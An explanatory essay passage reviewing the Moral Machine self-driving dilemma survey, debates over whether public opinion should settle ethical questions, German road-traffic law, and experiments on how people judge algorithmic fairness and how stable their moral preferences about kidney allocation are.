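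This is reassuring about age, sex, income and education, but the method assumes that people who took the survey think like demographically similar people who did not. A retired woman who seeks out a website about fatal car crashes may not be typical of retired women. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, and they did not repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries.

The worldwide averages also depend on how much weight each country gets. Awad and colleagues weighted every decision equally, which gave the most influence to countries with many visitors, such as the United States and Russia. Weighting every country equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, and weighting countries by population would favour China and India. The researchers considered all three methods defensible but open to criticism.

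### What the dilemmas leave out

A real car can usually brake and has more than two options. Awad and colleagues explained in 2020 that they had deliberately left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely because it would have let visitors avoid the hard choice. The dilemmas also made every death certain and every character's identity known, which the researchers called technologically unrealistic. For example, the result on social status came from dilemmas between homeless people and executives, but a real car is unlikely to be able to identify which pedestrians are executives.

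They defended the simplicity as a way to find general principles, since a realistic crash involves so many factors that answers about it would apply to little else. Paulo and colleagues discuss a related defence of unrealistic thought experiments: philosophers learn by comparing people's responses to two similar cases, not from either response alone. They think this defence could work for the Moral Machine in principle, perhaps with small changes to its design. It would support the finding that people favour the young over the old, all else being equal, but it would give little indication of how strong that preference would be in real traffic.

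Self-driving cars mostly distribute small risks, for example by driving a little closer to a cyclist than to a truck. Awad and colleagues imagine that ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both would kill 20 people, so the preference for saving more lives does not help choose between them. The researchers conceded that the Moral Machine's answers do not solve this kind of problem, but thought they were a useful starting point for studying it.

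### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine gave visitors no option to have the car ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected people's answers. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, chosen to roughly match each country's population by age, sex and ethnicity, how to program self-driving cars. About half had to choose between, for example, killing elderly people to save children and killing children to save elderly people. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

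The last column of this table comes from a second study, in which 843 Americans could choose to have the car ignore the feature in question when deciding who lives and dies.

| Question | Favoured group when forced to choose | Chose equal treatment | Chose it after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children or elderly people | Children, 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Women or men | Women, 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
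| More people or fewer | More, 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Bigman and Gray's forced choices were much more lopsided than those in the Moral Machine, where visitors spared women in only 56 per cent of the dilemmas about sex. Bigman and Gray asked about one feature at a time, whereas the Moral Machine combined each feature with traffic signals, passengers and swerving, so visitors who would favour women only to break a tie often had another reason to choose.

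In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's researchers objected that the third option was more attractive because it was the only one that did not mention killing. The drop after rewording supports their objection. But most people still wanted the car to ignore age, and much larger majorities wanted it to ignore sex, fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). In a third study, nine in ten of 993 Americans chose a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die, over one that also considered personal features such as age, sex and status.

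The reply also argued that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it in their own answers, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. It would have disappeared only if nearly everyone had ignored age. Suppose 49 per cent of visitors always spared the young and the other 51 per cent ignored age. The young would then survive in 49 + 25.5 = 74.5 per cent of the dilemmas, which gives the published AMCE of 0.49. The average is therefore compatible with a majority who wanted the car to ignore age.

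The researchers also had unpublished data from an optional page that let visitors express indifference after a session. The page showed nine sliders, each set to the website's estimate of the visitor's preference, and visitors could move any of them to the middle. More than 585,000 people moved at least one. They still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, the most common position was the middle. Only the status results clearly contradicted the answers to the dilemmas. Visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, but the same visitors tended to put the status slider in the middle. The researchers thought the dilemmas might have exposed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

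Paulo and colleagues suspect that some visitors left the sliders near their starting positions to avoid contradicting their earlier choices. The slider data also come from the website's visitors, so they don't address the problem of who took part.

"Equal treatment" is ambiguous. A car that always stays on course ignores who the victims are, but it does not give them equal chances, since whoever is in its path dies. Choosing at random gives equal chances but would kill the larger group half the time. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore replaced the vague third option with one of three specific rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. They asked 102 people about dilemmas of age, sex and status.

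Participants chose the impartial option 68 per cent of the time. Staying on course was the most popular rule, at 76 per cent, followed by random choice at 67 and alternation at 61. The kind of dilemma mattered more than the rule. Participants chose impartiality in 90 per cent of the dilemmas about sex and 74 per cent of those about status, but in only 41 per cent of those about age, where most preferred to save the child. The sample is small, but the result on sex agrees with Bigman and Gray's. On age, the share who wanted impartiality was 77, 61 and 41 per cent in three studies with different wording, so none of these figures is a reliable measure of what the public wants.

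According to Paulo and colleagues, De Freitas and Cikara found that people are more outraged by self-driving cars that deliberately kill members of one social group than by cars that choose at random, even when the victims are not from the group people favour.

### Comparing language models with people

Researchers have also put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models, beginning with *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023). A follow-up, *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), gave the models different personas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generated 10,000 dilemmas, calculated each model's nine AMCEs and measured their distance from the human ones. This distance is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. It is a poor measure of whether a model's choices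 are acceptable. A model that ignored age, sex, fitness and status, as the German rules require, but matched people on everything else would be √(0.49² + 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²) = 0.63 from the human average. A model that was off by 0.2 on all nine preferences would be slightly closer, at 0.60.

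## Arguments over whether public opinion should decide ethical questions

Comparing a language model with the Moral Machine's averages shows something about the model's ethics only if those averages deserve some authority. People who want to consult the public make three different claims about the value of its answers, and an argument against one may not refute the others.

### Verdict, evidence or advice

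The strongest claim is that public opinion settles what is right. Some moral relativists could accept a version of it, because they think the truth of a moral judgment depends on the beliefs and practices of a person or group. Paulo and colleagues point out that relativism makes it easier to give weight to public preferences, but a relativist can still doubt that a website captures a society's morality. The philosopher John Harris accused the Moral Machine's researchers of claiming that public opinion settles what is right, and compared them to people who decide whether the world is flat by asking which answer the public would prefer. But in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, members of the team reject the view that "what is popular is always right" and say that nobody should turn the survey's answers directly into policy or code.

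A more modest claim is that public opinion is evidence of what is right, much as a witness's statement is evidence of what happened. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) defend this view in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They think a moral intuition gives some support to a policy, more if people in different cultures share it, and none if it turns out to come from prejudice.

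Awad and colleagues claim only that policymakers must know what the public thinks if they want to govern with its consent, so on this view the survey is only a kind of advice.

### The survey team's replies to critics

In 2020 Awad and colleagues answered seven objections to putting such dilemmas to the public. One was that ordinary people are too naive to be consulted. They replied that experts should set the rules, with public preferences used only as information or to break a tie when the experts disagree. This reply works because respondents need to do very little under it. Experts know more about traffic and law than the public does, but their moral intuitions may be no more reliable. Paulo and colleagues quote Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no level of philosophical expertise that makes moral judgments less sensitive to the order and wording of questions.

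Another objection was that the dilemmas are too simple. The team's defence, that simple cases isolate general principles, is reasonable but incomplete. Real cars face risks rather than certainties, as a reply to the survey in The Conversation pointed out on the day the results appeared. Suppose a car must accept either a 10 per cent chance of killing a child or a 50 per cent chance of killing a pensioner. If it minimises expected harm, it should endanger the pensioner only if the child's death counts as more than five times as bad. The survey found that most visitors would spare the child, but not how much worse they thought the child's death was. A survey that varied the probabilities could measure this. Even then, current cars cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, as Hölzer (2025) pointed out in *Enter Technico*.

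Critics also called the dilemmas too improbable, because they require the brakes to fail as the car approaches a crossing at an unsafe speed and the pedestrians to stand still. Awad and colleagues replied that a single crash of this kind could badly damage public trust, and that cars constantly make smaller choices about who bears risk. Both points show that the subject matters, but the second weakens the case for this survey, which did not ask about small risks.

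The objection that people do not act as they say they would is harder to answer. Awad and colleagues replied that they wanted people's judgments from an armchair, because a car can follow a considered rule where a frightened driver can only react. This is a good answer to proposals to test people in a driving simulator. But people also depart from their stated views when they have time to think. Savulescu and colleagues describe an earlier survey by some of Awad's colleagues, in which 76 per cent of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. On a scale of 1 to 100, participants rated their willingness to buy a car that would protect them and their families at 50, and a car that would sacrifice them at 19. They were also less willing to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives. Someone can consistently want a rule for everyone and be reluctant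 to follow it alone, as with taxes. Still, a government that considered only which cars people said they preferred would underestimate the resistance to its rule.

Savulescu and colleagues give a starker example from medicine. In a survey, fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90 per cent of women who receive the diagnosis do. Some of this gap may exist because women who choose to have the test differ from those who don't, so it may overstate how far women's conduct departs from their opinions.

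Two other objections look weaker now. Some critics thought it was too early to regulate such crashes. The team answered that it was not too early to collect opinions, and Germany passed a law on such crashes the following year. Others feared that the dilemmas would frighten people away from self-driving cars, but the team tested this and found no sign that seeing the dilemmas made attitudes worse.

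The last objection was that the debate distracts carmakers from safety. Awad and colleagues replied that social scientists could do the surveys and leave the engineers to their work. This would save the engineers' time, but the surveys could still distract the public. Zvolenszky (2025), in *MIT's Moral Machine Experiment*, argued that the survey helped to move discussion away from how people and machines share responsibility for crashes, including those of partly automated cars, and that the questionnaire's design made this foreseeable. The website asked only what the car should do, so visitors could not say that a driver should have been watching or that a manufacturer should have fitted better brakes. It is less clear how much the survey changed the debate, since academic papers on such dilemmas had begun to appear by 2014, two years before the website opened. The philosopher Hubert Etienne,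 as summarised by Rigley (2022) in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, has a related worry that if a car makes the ethical decision, nobody may be left to answer for it, because a car is not a moral agent.

### From what people prefer to what ought to be done

Even if a perfectly designed survey showed that most people would spare the young, it would not follow that cars ought to spare them. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". The argument needs another premise, such as "cars ought to do what most people prefer". This premise is itself a moral claim, and a second survey could not establish it, because a vote in its favour would count only if the premise were already true.

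Majorities can also be morally wrong. Savulescu and colleagues point out that large majorities once believed that women were subordinate, that white people were superior and that heretics deserved punishment. If most people today wanted cars to save members of their own ethnic group first, policymakers should not follow that preference. The Moral Machine did not ask about race or nationality, and the reply in The Conversation praised this omission. But the researchers made a moral judgment when they left those questions out, before they had collected any answers. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue more generally in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that someone must decide whose views count, how to measure them and which aggregation rule to use, so collecting opinions moves the moral decisions into those choices, where they are often harder to see.

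The objection refutes anyone who treats a poll result as the answer to an ethical question and gives no further argument. The two weaker claims still stand if their defenders can supply a better premise. Possible premises are that large groups tend to judge well and that a government owes its citizens a say.

### When many judgments are better than one

In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majorities. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each person has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. If they judge independently, a majority of 11 people is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

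Independence matters just as much. Suppose people estimate a quantity, such as how much worse one death is than another. Their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The error of the average of n estimates then has this variance:

σ² × [1/n + ρ × (1 − 1/n)]

If people's errors are uncorrelated, the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. But with a correlation of 0.2, even a million people can't bring it below 0.2σ², the variance for five people with independent errors.

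Moral errors are probably correlated, because people pick up prejudices from the same parents, schools and newspapers. The Moral Machine's visitors also saw the same pictures, and most were young men. Agreement between countries with different traditions is therefore better evidence than the 40 million answers, as Savulescu and colleagues suggest when they stress agreement across cultures. But such agreement would not expose a prejudice that all cultures share. Savulescu and colleagues mention the preference for humans over animals as one that later generations may condemn.

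Etienne objects that adding up uninformed beliefs cannot produce reasoned knowledge. Condorcet's theorem shows that adding up beliefs can produce accurate answers from people who are individually unreliable, though Etienne is right that it does not produce reasons. The greater difficulty is that the theorem assumes people do better than chance, and nobody can check whether they do on a moral question. The worth of a life cannot be counted the way beans in a jar can be after a crowd has guessed their number.

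### Consent when people disagree

The argument from consent can hold even if the public is wrong. Savulescu and colleagues observe that no ethical theory is generally accepted, so a government that ignored the public would have to impose one contested theory, possibly the one that suited its own biases. They argue that, in a democracy, matching public preferences counts in a policy's favour, although other reasons can outweigh it.

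This is a strong argument for giving the public a role, but a weaker one for using a web survey. According to The Conversation's reply, the democratic way to handle moral disagreement is for citizens to take part, debate and justify their choices to each other. A driver who killed someone could not justify it by saying that most people would have done the same. A law that most people dislike can also be legitimate if they elected the representatives who passed it. Visitors to the Moral Machine did not elect representatives or hear opposing arguments. A minority also has little reason to consent if the majority can outvote it on whose lives to save. For example, Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70 per cent elderly and votes to save the elderly.

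### Screening preferences before using them

Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019), in *From public preferences to ethical policy*, proposed a middle course in which public preferences should influence the design of cars only after someone has screened them for bias, and only as far as they match major ethical theories. The 2021 paper turned this into a procedure called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts the philosopher John Rawls's method, in which a person revises judgments about particular cases and general principles until the two fit together. The collective version starts from the public's judgments instead of one person's.

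Policymakers first gather opinions, preferably from surveys and from citizens' juries that have time to deliberate. They discard answers that depend on wording or mood, or that come from an unrepresentative group, and check stated preferences against behavior where they can. They then compare the remaining preferences with several ethical theories, giving strong weight to those that most theories support and none to those that most reject, however popular.

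Savulescu and colleagues tried this with three theories. Their Kantian view forbids trading one person's rights for another's benefit. Under utilitarianism, the right choice is whatever produces the most well-being. Under contractualism, the right rule is the one people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the accident. The first three preferences in this table come from the Moral Machine and the last from a separate study.

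| Preference for saving | Kantian view | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | Against, if strict | For | For | Use it |
| The young | Against | For | For, if the age gap is large | Deliberate further |
| Women | Against | Against | Against | Discard it |
| People without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Depends on severity | Research further |

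The qualification about age draws on a study of scarce intensive care. Participants choosing between two infants usually saved the one who would live longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the expected lifespans were close, such as 40 and 41 years. 107 of 109 participants would save five lives over one without tossing a coin.

The procedure deals well with easy cases, such as explaining why a car should not act on a preference for women even if millions share it. But its first step was too lenient here. Savulescu and colleagues accepted the Moral Machine's data as robust, partly because the sample was huge and partly because visitors answered alike whether they saw pictures or text. Even a huge sample of volunteers may be unrepresentative, and Bigman and Gray had already shown that many answers change when people can choose equal treatment.

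The second step is also vague where it matters most, when some theories support a popular preference and others reject it, as with age. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no recipe for such cases. Hölzer makes the same criticism of a 2025 book by Paulo and Kirchmair that adopts the method. A later article, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, concedes that it is still unclear when to revise the theory and when to revise the intuition. Counting theories does not help much, because the count depends on who draws up the list. For example, a panel with two Kantian theories and one utilitarian theory would reach a different result on age.

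### What German law allows

Germany's 2017 ethics commission took the Kantian side on age by banning distinctions based on personal features. The ban rules out the survey's preference for sparing the young, and it also covers gender and physical or mental constitution.

The commission had more difficulty deciding whether the number of victims should matter. According to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023), it said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but also that nobody may offset victims against one another. Its members could not agree on a single explanation. They cited a constitutional court ruling about hijacked aircraft, under which the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. But they also noted that when a car is programmed, nobody knows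 who the victims will be, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including those later killed under it.

Germany's parliament adopted only part of this in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires self-driving cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid harming one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. A 2022 decree adds that a car may not put its occupants' lives ahead of the lives of other road users. A German majority could change these rules, but not in a way that violated constitutional rights.

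The act neither requires a car to kill one person to save several nor forbids it. Kirchmair considers this omission a failing and argues that the European right to life may support saving the larger number. The Moral Machine's team would let public opinion break this kind of tie, and used the commission's two conflicting statements as its example.

Researchers disagree about whether the public wants automated cars to save the greater number of people. Hölzer believes that the figures usually quoted from Bigman and Gray's second study are reversed, and that 81.6 per cent of participants, not 17.9, chose equal treatment over saving more people. The usual reading is more plausible. The study's new wording made equal treatment less popular when the choice involved age or sex, but on Hölzer's reading it would have doubled support for equal treatment when the groups differed in size. A law that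 followed the majority would still be hard to apply in some cases because, as Hölzer notes, current cars cannot always tell how many people are in front of them.

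## Experiments on what people call fair and whether their answers hold

Rewording one option changed what many of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted from a self-driving car. Opinions about statistical fairness also depend on how researchers ask, and some people answer the same question differently a few days later.

### Which statistical rule people follow

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the criterion people use to judge fairness without asking them to name one. Each participant saw the race and sex of ten imaginary defendants, whether each reoffended, and what two equally accurate programs had predicted. Participants picked the program they thought discriminated more and explained their choice.

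The researchers compared the answers with four criteria: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates, and equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong). A computer first gave each criterion a 25 per cent probability of being the one the participant followed, then updated the probabilities after every answer. For example, a follower of demographic parity might pick the first program with a probability of 0.7, and followers of the other three criteria with a probability of 0.4. If the participant picks it, the probability of demographic parity rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 3 × 0.4), or 37 per cent. Five answers like this in a row would raise it to 85 per cent. The computer chose each question to best separate the remaining criteria, so 20 questions were enough, whereas at least 600 would have been needed if they were chosen at random.

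The experiment had 100 participants for crime and 100 for a version about skin cancer. Demographic parity matched 80 people in the crime group and 73 in the cancer group with a probability above 80 per cent, and no other criterion matched more than four people in either group. The researchers had expected equal error rates to match the most people for crime and equal accuracy to match the most for cancer.

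The design may have favoured demographic parity, because participants could check it by counting the predictions for each group, while the other criteria required comparing predictions with outcomes. When the researchers calculated and displayed these figures for participants, 17 of 20 still matched demographic parity in the crime scenario, but only nine of 20 did in the cancer scenario. Srivastava and colleagues count both results as majorities, but nine of 20 is less than half. The programs were also equally accurate, so participants never had to give up accuracy for parity. In a separate survey, participants chose between a program that was right for 89 per cent of women and 99 per cent of men, one that was right for 86 per cent of both, and a compromise. They gave accuracy more weight when the disease was skin cancer than when it was flu.

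By contrast, nobody in Luo and colleagues' lending study chose demographic parity. The two studies differed in both subject and task, and neither shows which difference mattered.

*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) makes the more basic objection that research of this kind assumes people judge fairness well enough for their answers to serve as the standard for mathematical definitions of fairness. Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive, but they also argue that the most appropriate criterion is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness, which is a moral claim their experiment can't support.

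### When a gap looks justified

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of infra-marginality in which participants learned something about why two groups might get different results. The study used differences in accuracy as a simpler stand-in for differences in risk. In one of its 28 questions, a hospital's cancer program is 88 per cent accurate when trained only on patients of Race A and 78 per cent accurate when trained only on patients of Race B, and there are three times as many records for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three final programs: one with 88 per cent accuracy for both races, one with 83 per cent for both, and one with 88 per cent for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B.

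When the separate programs were equally accurate, participants rated equal accuracy as fairer than a gap. When the separate programs were ten points apart, participants gave the highest average rating to the final program that kept the gap. This is odd, because 88 per cent accuracy for everyone would help patients of Race B without harming patients of Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate programs as a baseline and disliked departures from it. Some may also have doubted that anyone could build the better program.

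The ratings also depended on how much data each group had. When the group with better predictions had three or 20 times as many records, the ratings of the three programs did not differ significantly. When it had fewer records, participants rated keeping the gap significantly higher in three of four comparisons. They seem to have reasoned that extra data could explain better predictions, but that better predictions from less data suggest the disease is easier to detect in that group.

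The study tested only a ten-point gap, so it can't show how opinions change as the gap grows. The participants were also unusual, since the researchers recruited mainly through computer science mailing lists, student dormitories and data science groups, and kept only 85 of the 380 people who started. Still, if a regulator asks people whether accuracy should be equal without explaining why it differs, some may say yes who would say no if they knew the reason.

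People's answers can also change with the stakes. In *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of ‘Fairer’ Algorithms*, Webb, Davoust and colleagues collected 106 responses about five ways of assigning students to courses. Methods that protected the least satisfied student got 77 per cent of the choices. Participants were split on whether students with high grades should get priority, but many moved towards it when the places were in medical specialisms rather than a minor elective. Group discussions did not bring them closer to agreement.

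### Objectionable questions and personal stakes

People may object to the information a program uses before they consider its error rates. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses, including current charges, school grades and friends' arrests. For half of the ten, most respondents thought it unfair to use the information in bail decisions.

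The researchers also had people rate each kind of information on eight properties: how reliable, relevant and private it is, whether the defendant chose it, whether it causes crime, whether using it could trap people in a cycle of crime, whether it worsens results for a protected group, and whether membership of such a group causes it. A single formula based on these ratings correctly predicted more than 85 per cent of the time whether a person would call the information fair to use. The last two properties, which are most closely related to discrimination, made no statistically significant contribution to the predictions. In a pilot survey, respondents mentioned relevance in 74 per cent of their explanations.

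People disagreed mostly about the properties, for example whether having criminal friends causes crime. Those who agreed on the properties usually agreed on fairness. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore hope that data could settle some disputes that look moral. This is plausible for disputes about causes, but someone who finds a question distasteful may call it irrelevant for that reason, in which case their view of its fairness would determine their rating. Even so, a court could equalise every error rate and still rely on questions that most people reject.

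Most of these participants had nothing to gain from their answers. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) gave a stake to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They told the workers that the site was testing an algorithm for awarding a qualification that gives access to exclusive and often better-paid work. Each worker read that the algorithm's error rates were either similar or very different across demographic groups, and then received a random "pass" or "fail". Afterwards the researchers explained that the decision was not real.

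Passing raised workers' fairness ratings more than similar error rates did, although passing had a smaller effect on people with more education. Because the results were random, merit can't explain why workers who passed gave higher ratings. A lender that asked applicants about fairness after deciding on their loans would partly be measuring how many loans it had approved.

### Turning answers into a constraint

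Yaghini, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-dependent Mathematical Formulations of Fairness*, developed a way to build a new criterion from people's answers instead of choosing one from a list. It has three ingredients. Circumstance, c, consists of facts that should make no difference, such as race. Desert, d, is a score for how much leniency a defendant deserves, and utility, u, measures how much the defendant gains from the decision. Defendants with equal desert should have the same distribution of utility, whatever their circumstances:

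F(u given c, d) = F(u given c′, d)

F is the share of people whose utility is no higher than u. The condition resembles Loi and colleagues' principle of fair equality of chances, but here the public decides what counts as desert.

Each of 99 participants answered 55 questions. Some asked whether a feature could justify unequal decisions. Others showed two defendants and asked which of them deserved leniency more, or which gained more from the decision. Suppose a participant favours a defendant who will not reoffend over a first offender who will, even if the former has three prior convictions, but switches at five. Not reoffending then counts for about as much as four convictions, and the participant's desert score is:

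d = 4 × (1 if the defendant will not reoffend, otherwise 0) − prior convictions

The method estimates these weights with the bell-curve model that Noothigattu and colleagues used, and caps their total size. Suppose the participant also names race as a circumstance and counts release as the only benefit. A defendant with four convictions who will not reoffend has a desert of 0, and so does a first offender who will reoffend. Among defendants with this score, the program should release the same share of each race. If it releases 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, it breaks the rule by 20 percentage points. An engineer could limit the gap to 5 points at each level of desert and add these limits to the program's training as constraints.

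Equalised odds would never compare these two defendants, because only one of them reoffends. If the participant had given no weight to convictions, desert would depend only on reoffending, and the rule would be equalised odds.

Yaghini and colleagues combined the participants' answers by treating a feature as a circumstance if more than half of the participants did, and by averaging their weights for desert and utility. They also tried a hierarchical model. Averaging has the drawbacks for minorities described earlier, and the questions create another problem. Participants generally wanted features such as race, sex and age to count towards desert or benefit. The method fits a weight to every feature it shows, so a participant can call race irrelevant in one part and still give it a weight in the comparisons. If the desert score includes that weight, the constraint allows the program to treat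 races differently. Yaghini and colleagues say that practitioners should overrule judgments that break the law or reflect harmful stereotypes, so someone other than the participants has to check the result.

### The same patients on different days

A constraint or a weight fitted in one sitting is useful only if people would give similar answers later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. Six pairs of patients came back in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats hard to notice. They analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, where each of the six pairs appeared twice per session. This was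 one of the hard pairs:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Patient A got the kidney in 52.9 per cent of all answers. The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favoured the patient that person chose more often. Tossing a coin 20 times would give an average stability of about 59 per cent. The actual average was 86.4 per cent for this pair, 85.8 and 87.9 per cent for the two other hard pairs, and at least 99 per cent for the three easy ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

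When people depart from their usual choice 14 per cent of the time, two answers from the same person can differ more often than that. Given the average and spread of the scores for this pair, they would differ about one time in five.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with more people and eight features per patient. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

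Haste does not seem to explain why people's answers changed. For the pair in the table, Boerstler and colleagues found that participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck with it. The website also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. Answers varied most when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for fitting preference models, because close calls reveal the most about a person's weights.

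The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person gave the same prediction for 79.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 73.4 per cent for models of different people. The first figure may understate how consistent people are, because 60 answers are too few to recover even a perfectly consistent rule. Models fitted to an imaginary person who followed one fixed rule without error gave the same prediction for only 88.6 per cent of pairs, so the fitting could account for more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions.

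Keswani and colleagues found that models predicted some people's choices much less accurately than others'. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models both varied more than average than for people who were stable in both ways. Some of this gap is inevitable, because no model can reliably predict a choice that a person makes differently each time.

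### Offering a coin toss

Forcing people to choose can also hide that they have no clear preference. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) reports a pilot study with 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. In one group, 60 people had to choose a patient, while the 62 people in the other group could also choose to toss a coin.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
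| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | Not offered |
| Could toss a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If each coin toss counts as half a vote for each patient, the more popular patient gets 77 per cent in the second group, compared with 83 per cent in the group that had to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the coin-toss answers would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many people who asked for a coin toss were therefore leaning one way. Some may have wanted to give both patients a chance, as many people did in the studies of impartial cars. A system that records only forced choices would wrongly count this wish as a preference between the patients.

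Language models would be a poor substitute for the public in showing indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that several prominent models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin toss. Further training on a small number of examples often brought the models' choices and rate of indecision closer to people's.

### Reasoning that a weighted sum cannot express

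For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about how they chose between kidney patients and found several habits that do not fit the usual model, a weighted sum of features.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise changed the scale of a feature. For example, one participant cared whether a patient had any dependants but not whether there were one or two, because losing a parent would be terrible for a child either way. A fixed weight per dependant can't represent this, since the first dependant matters and the second adds nothing. Other people counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought dialysis became dangerous. The importance of one feature could also depend on another. For example, dependants could matter only if they were young.

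The interviewees also saw a pair much like the one in the table, and 12 of the 20 chose patient A. One person chose B for the longer life expectancy. Another chose A for the longer wait, thinking the other considerations cancelled out. A third chose A because ten more years would let a child grow up with a parent, but added "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The last two gave the same answer for quite different reasons, and they could easily disagree about a different pair of patients.

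Simple models can still predict well. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, more flexible models predicted 89 per cent of a person's answers on average, but weighted sums gave slightly more consistent predictions between sessions. The weighted sum fit no better when it used each patient's actual values as well as the differences between patients. Most interviewees also said that assigning weights was closest to their own strategy, although they could not give exact numbers. A weighted sum therefore seems adequate for predicting typical choices, but it may fail where a threshold matters, and it is a poor way to explain to a patient why someone else got the kidney.

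Researchers are trying to build these habits into the models. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses Boerstler and colleagues' data, along with simulated people who follow different rules of thumb. One simulated person scores the years of life gained by their logarithm, so going from one extra decade to two counts for 0.69, and from two to three for only 0.41.

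### Noise, discovery or a change of mind

The simplest explanation for the changing answers is noise. Keswani and colleagues argue that noise is not the full explanation, because answers vary more on difficult choices and among people who weigh many features. But in the bell-curve model, noise alone makes answers vary more on difficult choices. A person in that model makes their usual choice 58 per cent of the time when their utilities for the two options differ by 0.2, and 98 per cent of the time when they differ by 2.

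If the changes are noise, a single round of answers from many people may be enough to find what most of them prefer. Suppose 70 per cent of people favour patient A and everyone gives the wrong answer 14 per cent of the time. About 64 per cent of answers would then favour A (0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.14). The majority would look smaller than it is, however many people answered, but A would still win. The survey can produce the wrong winner if one side's supporters answer wrongly more often. If 55 per cent favour A but answer wrongly 20 per cent of the time, while B's supporters do so only 5 per cent of the time, A gets just 46 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session may be enough where preferences are clear, but that researchers should repeat hard questions on other days before basing an important policy on the answers.

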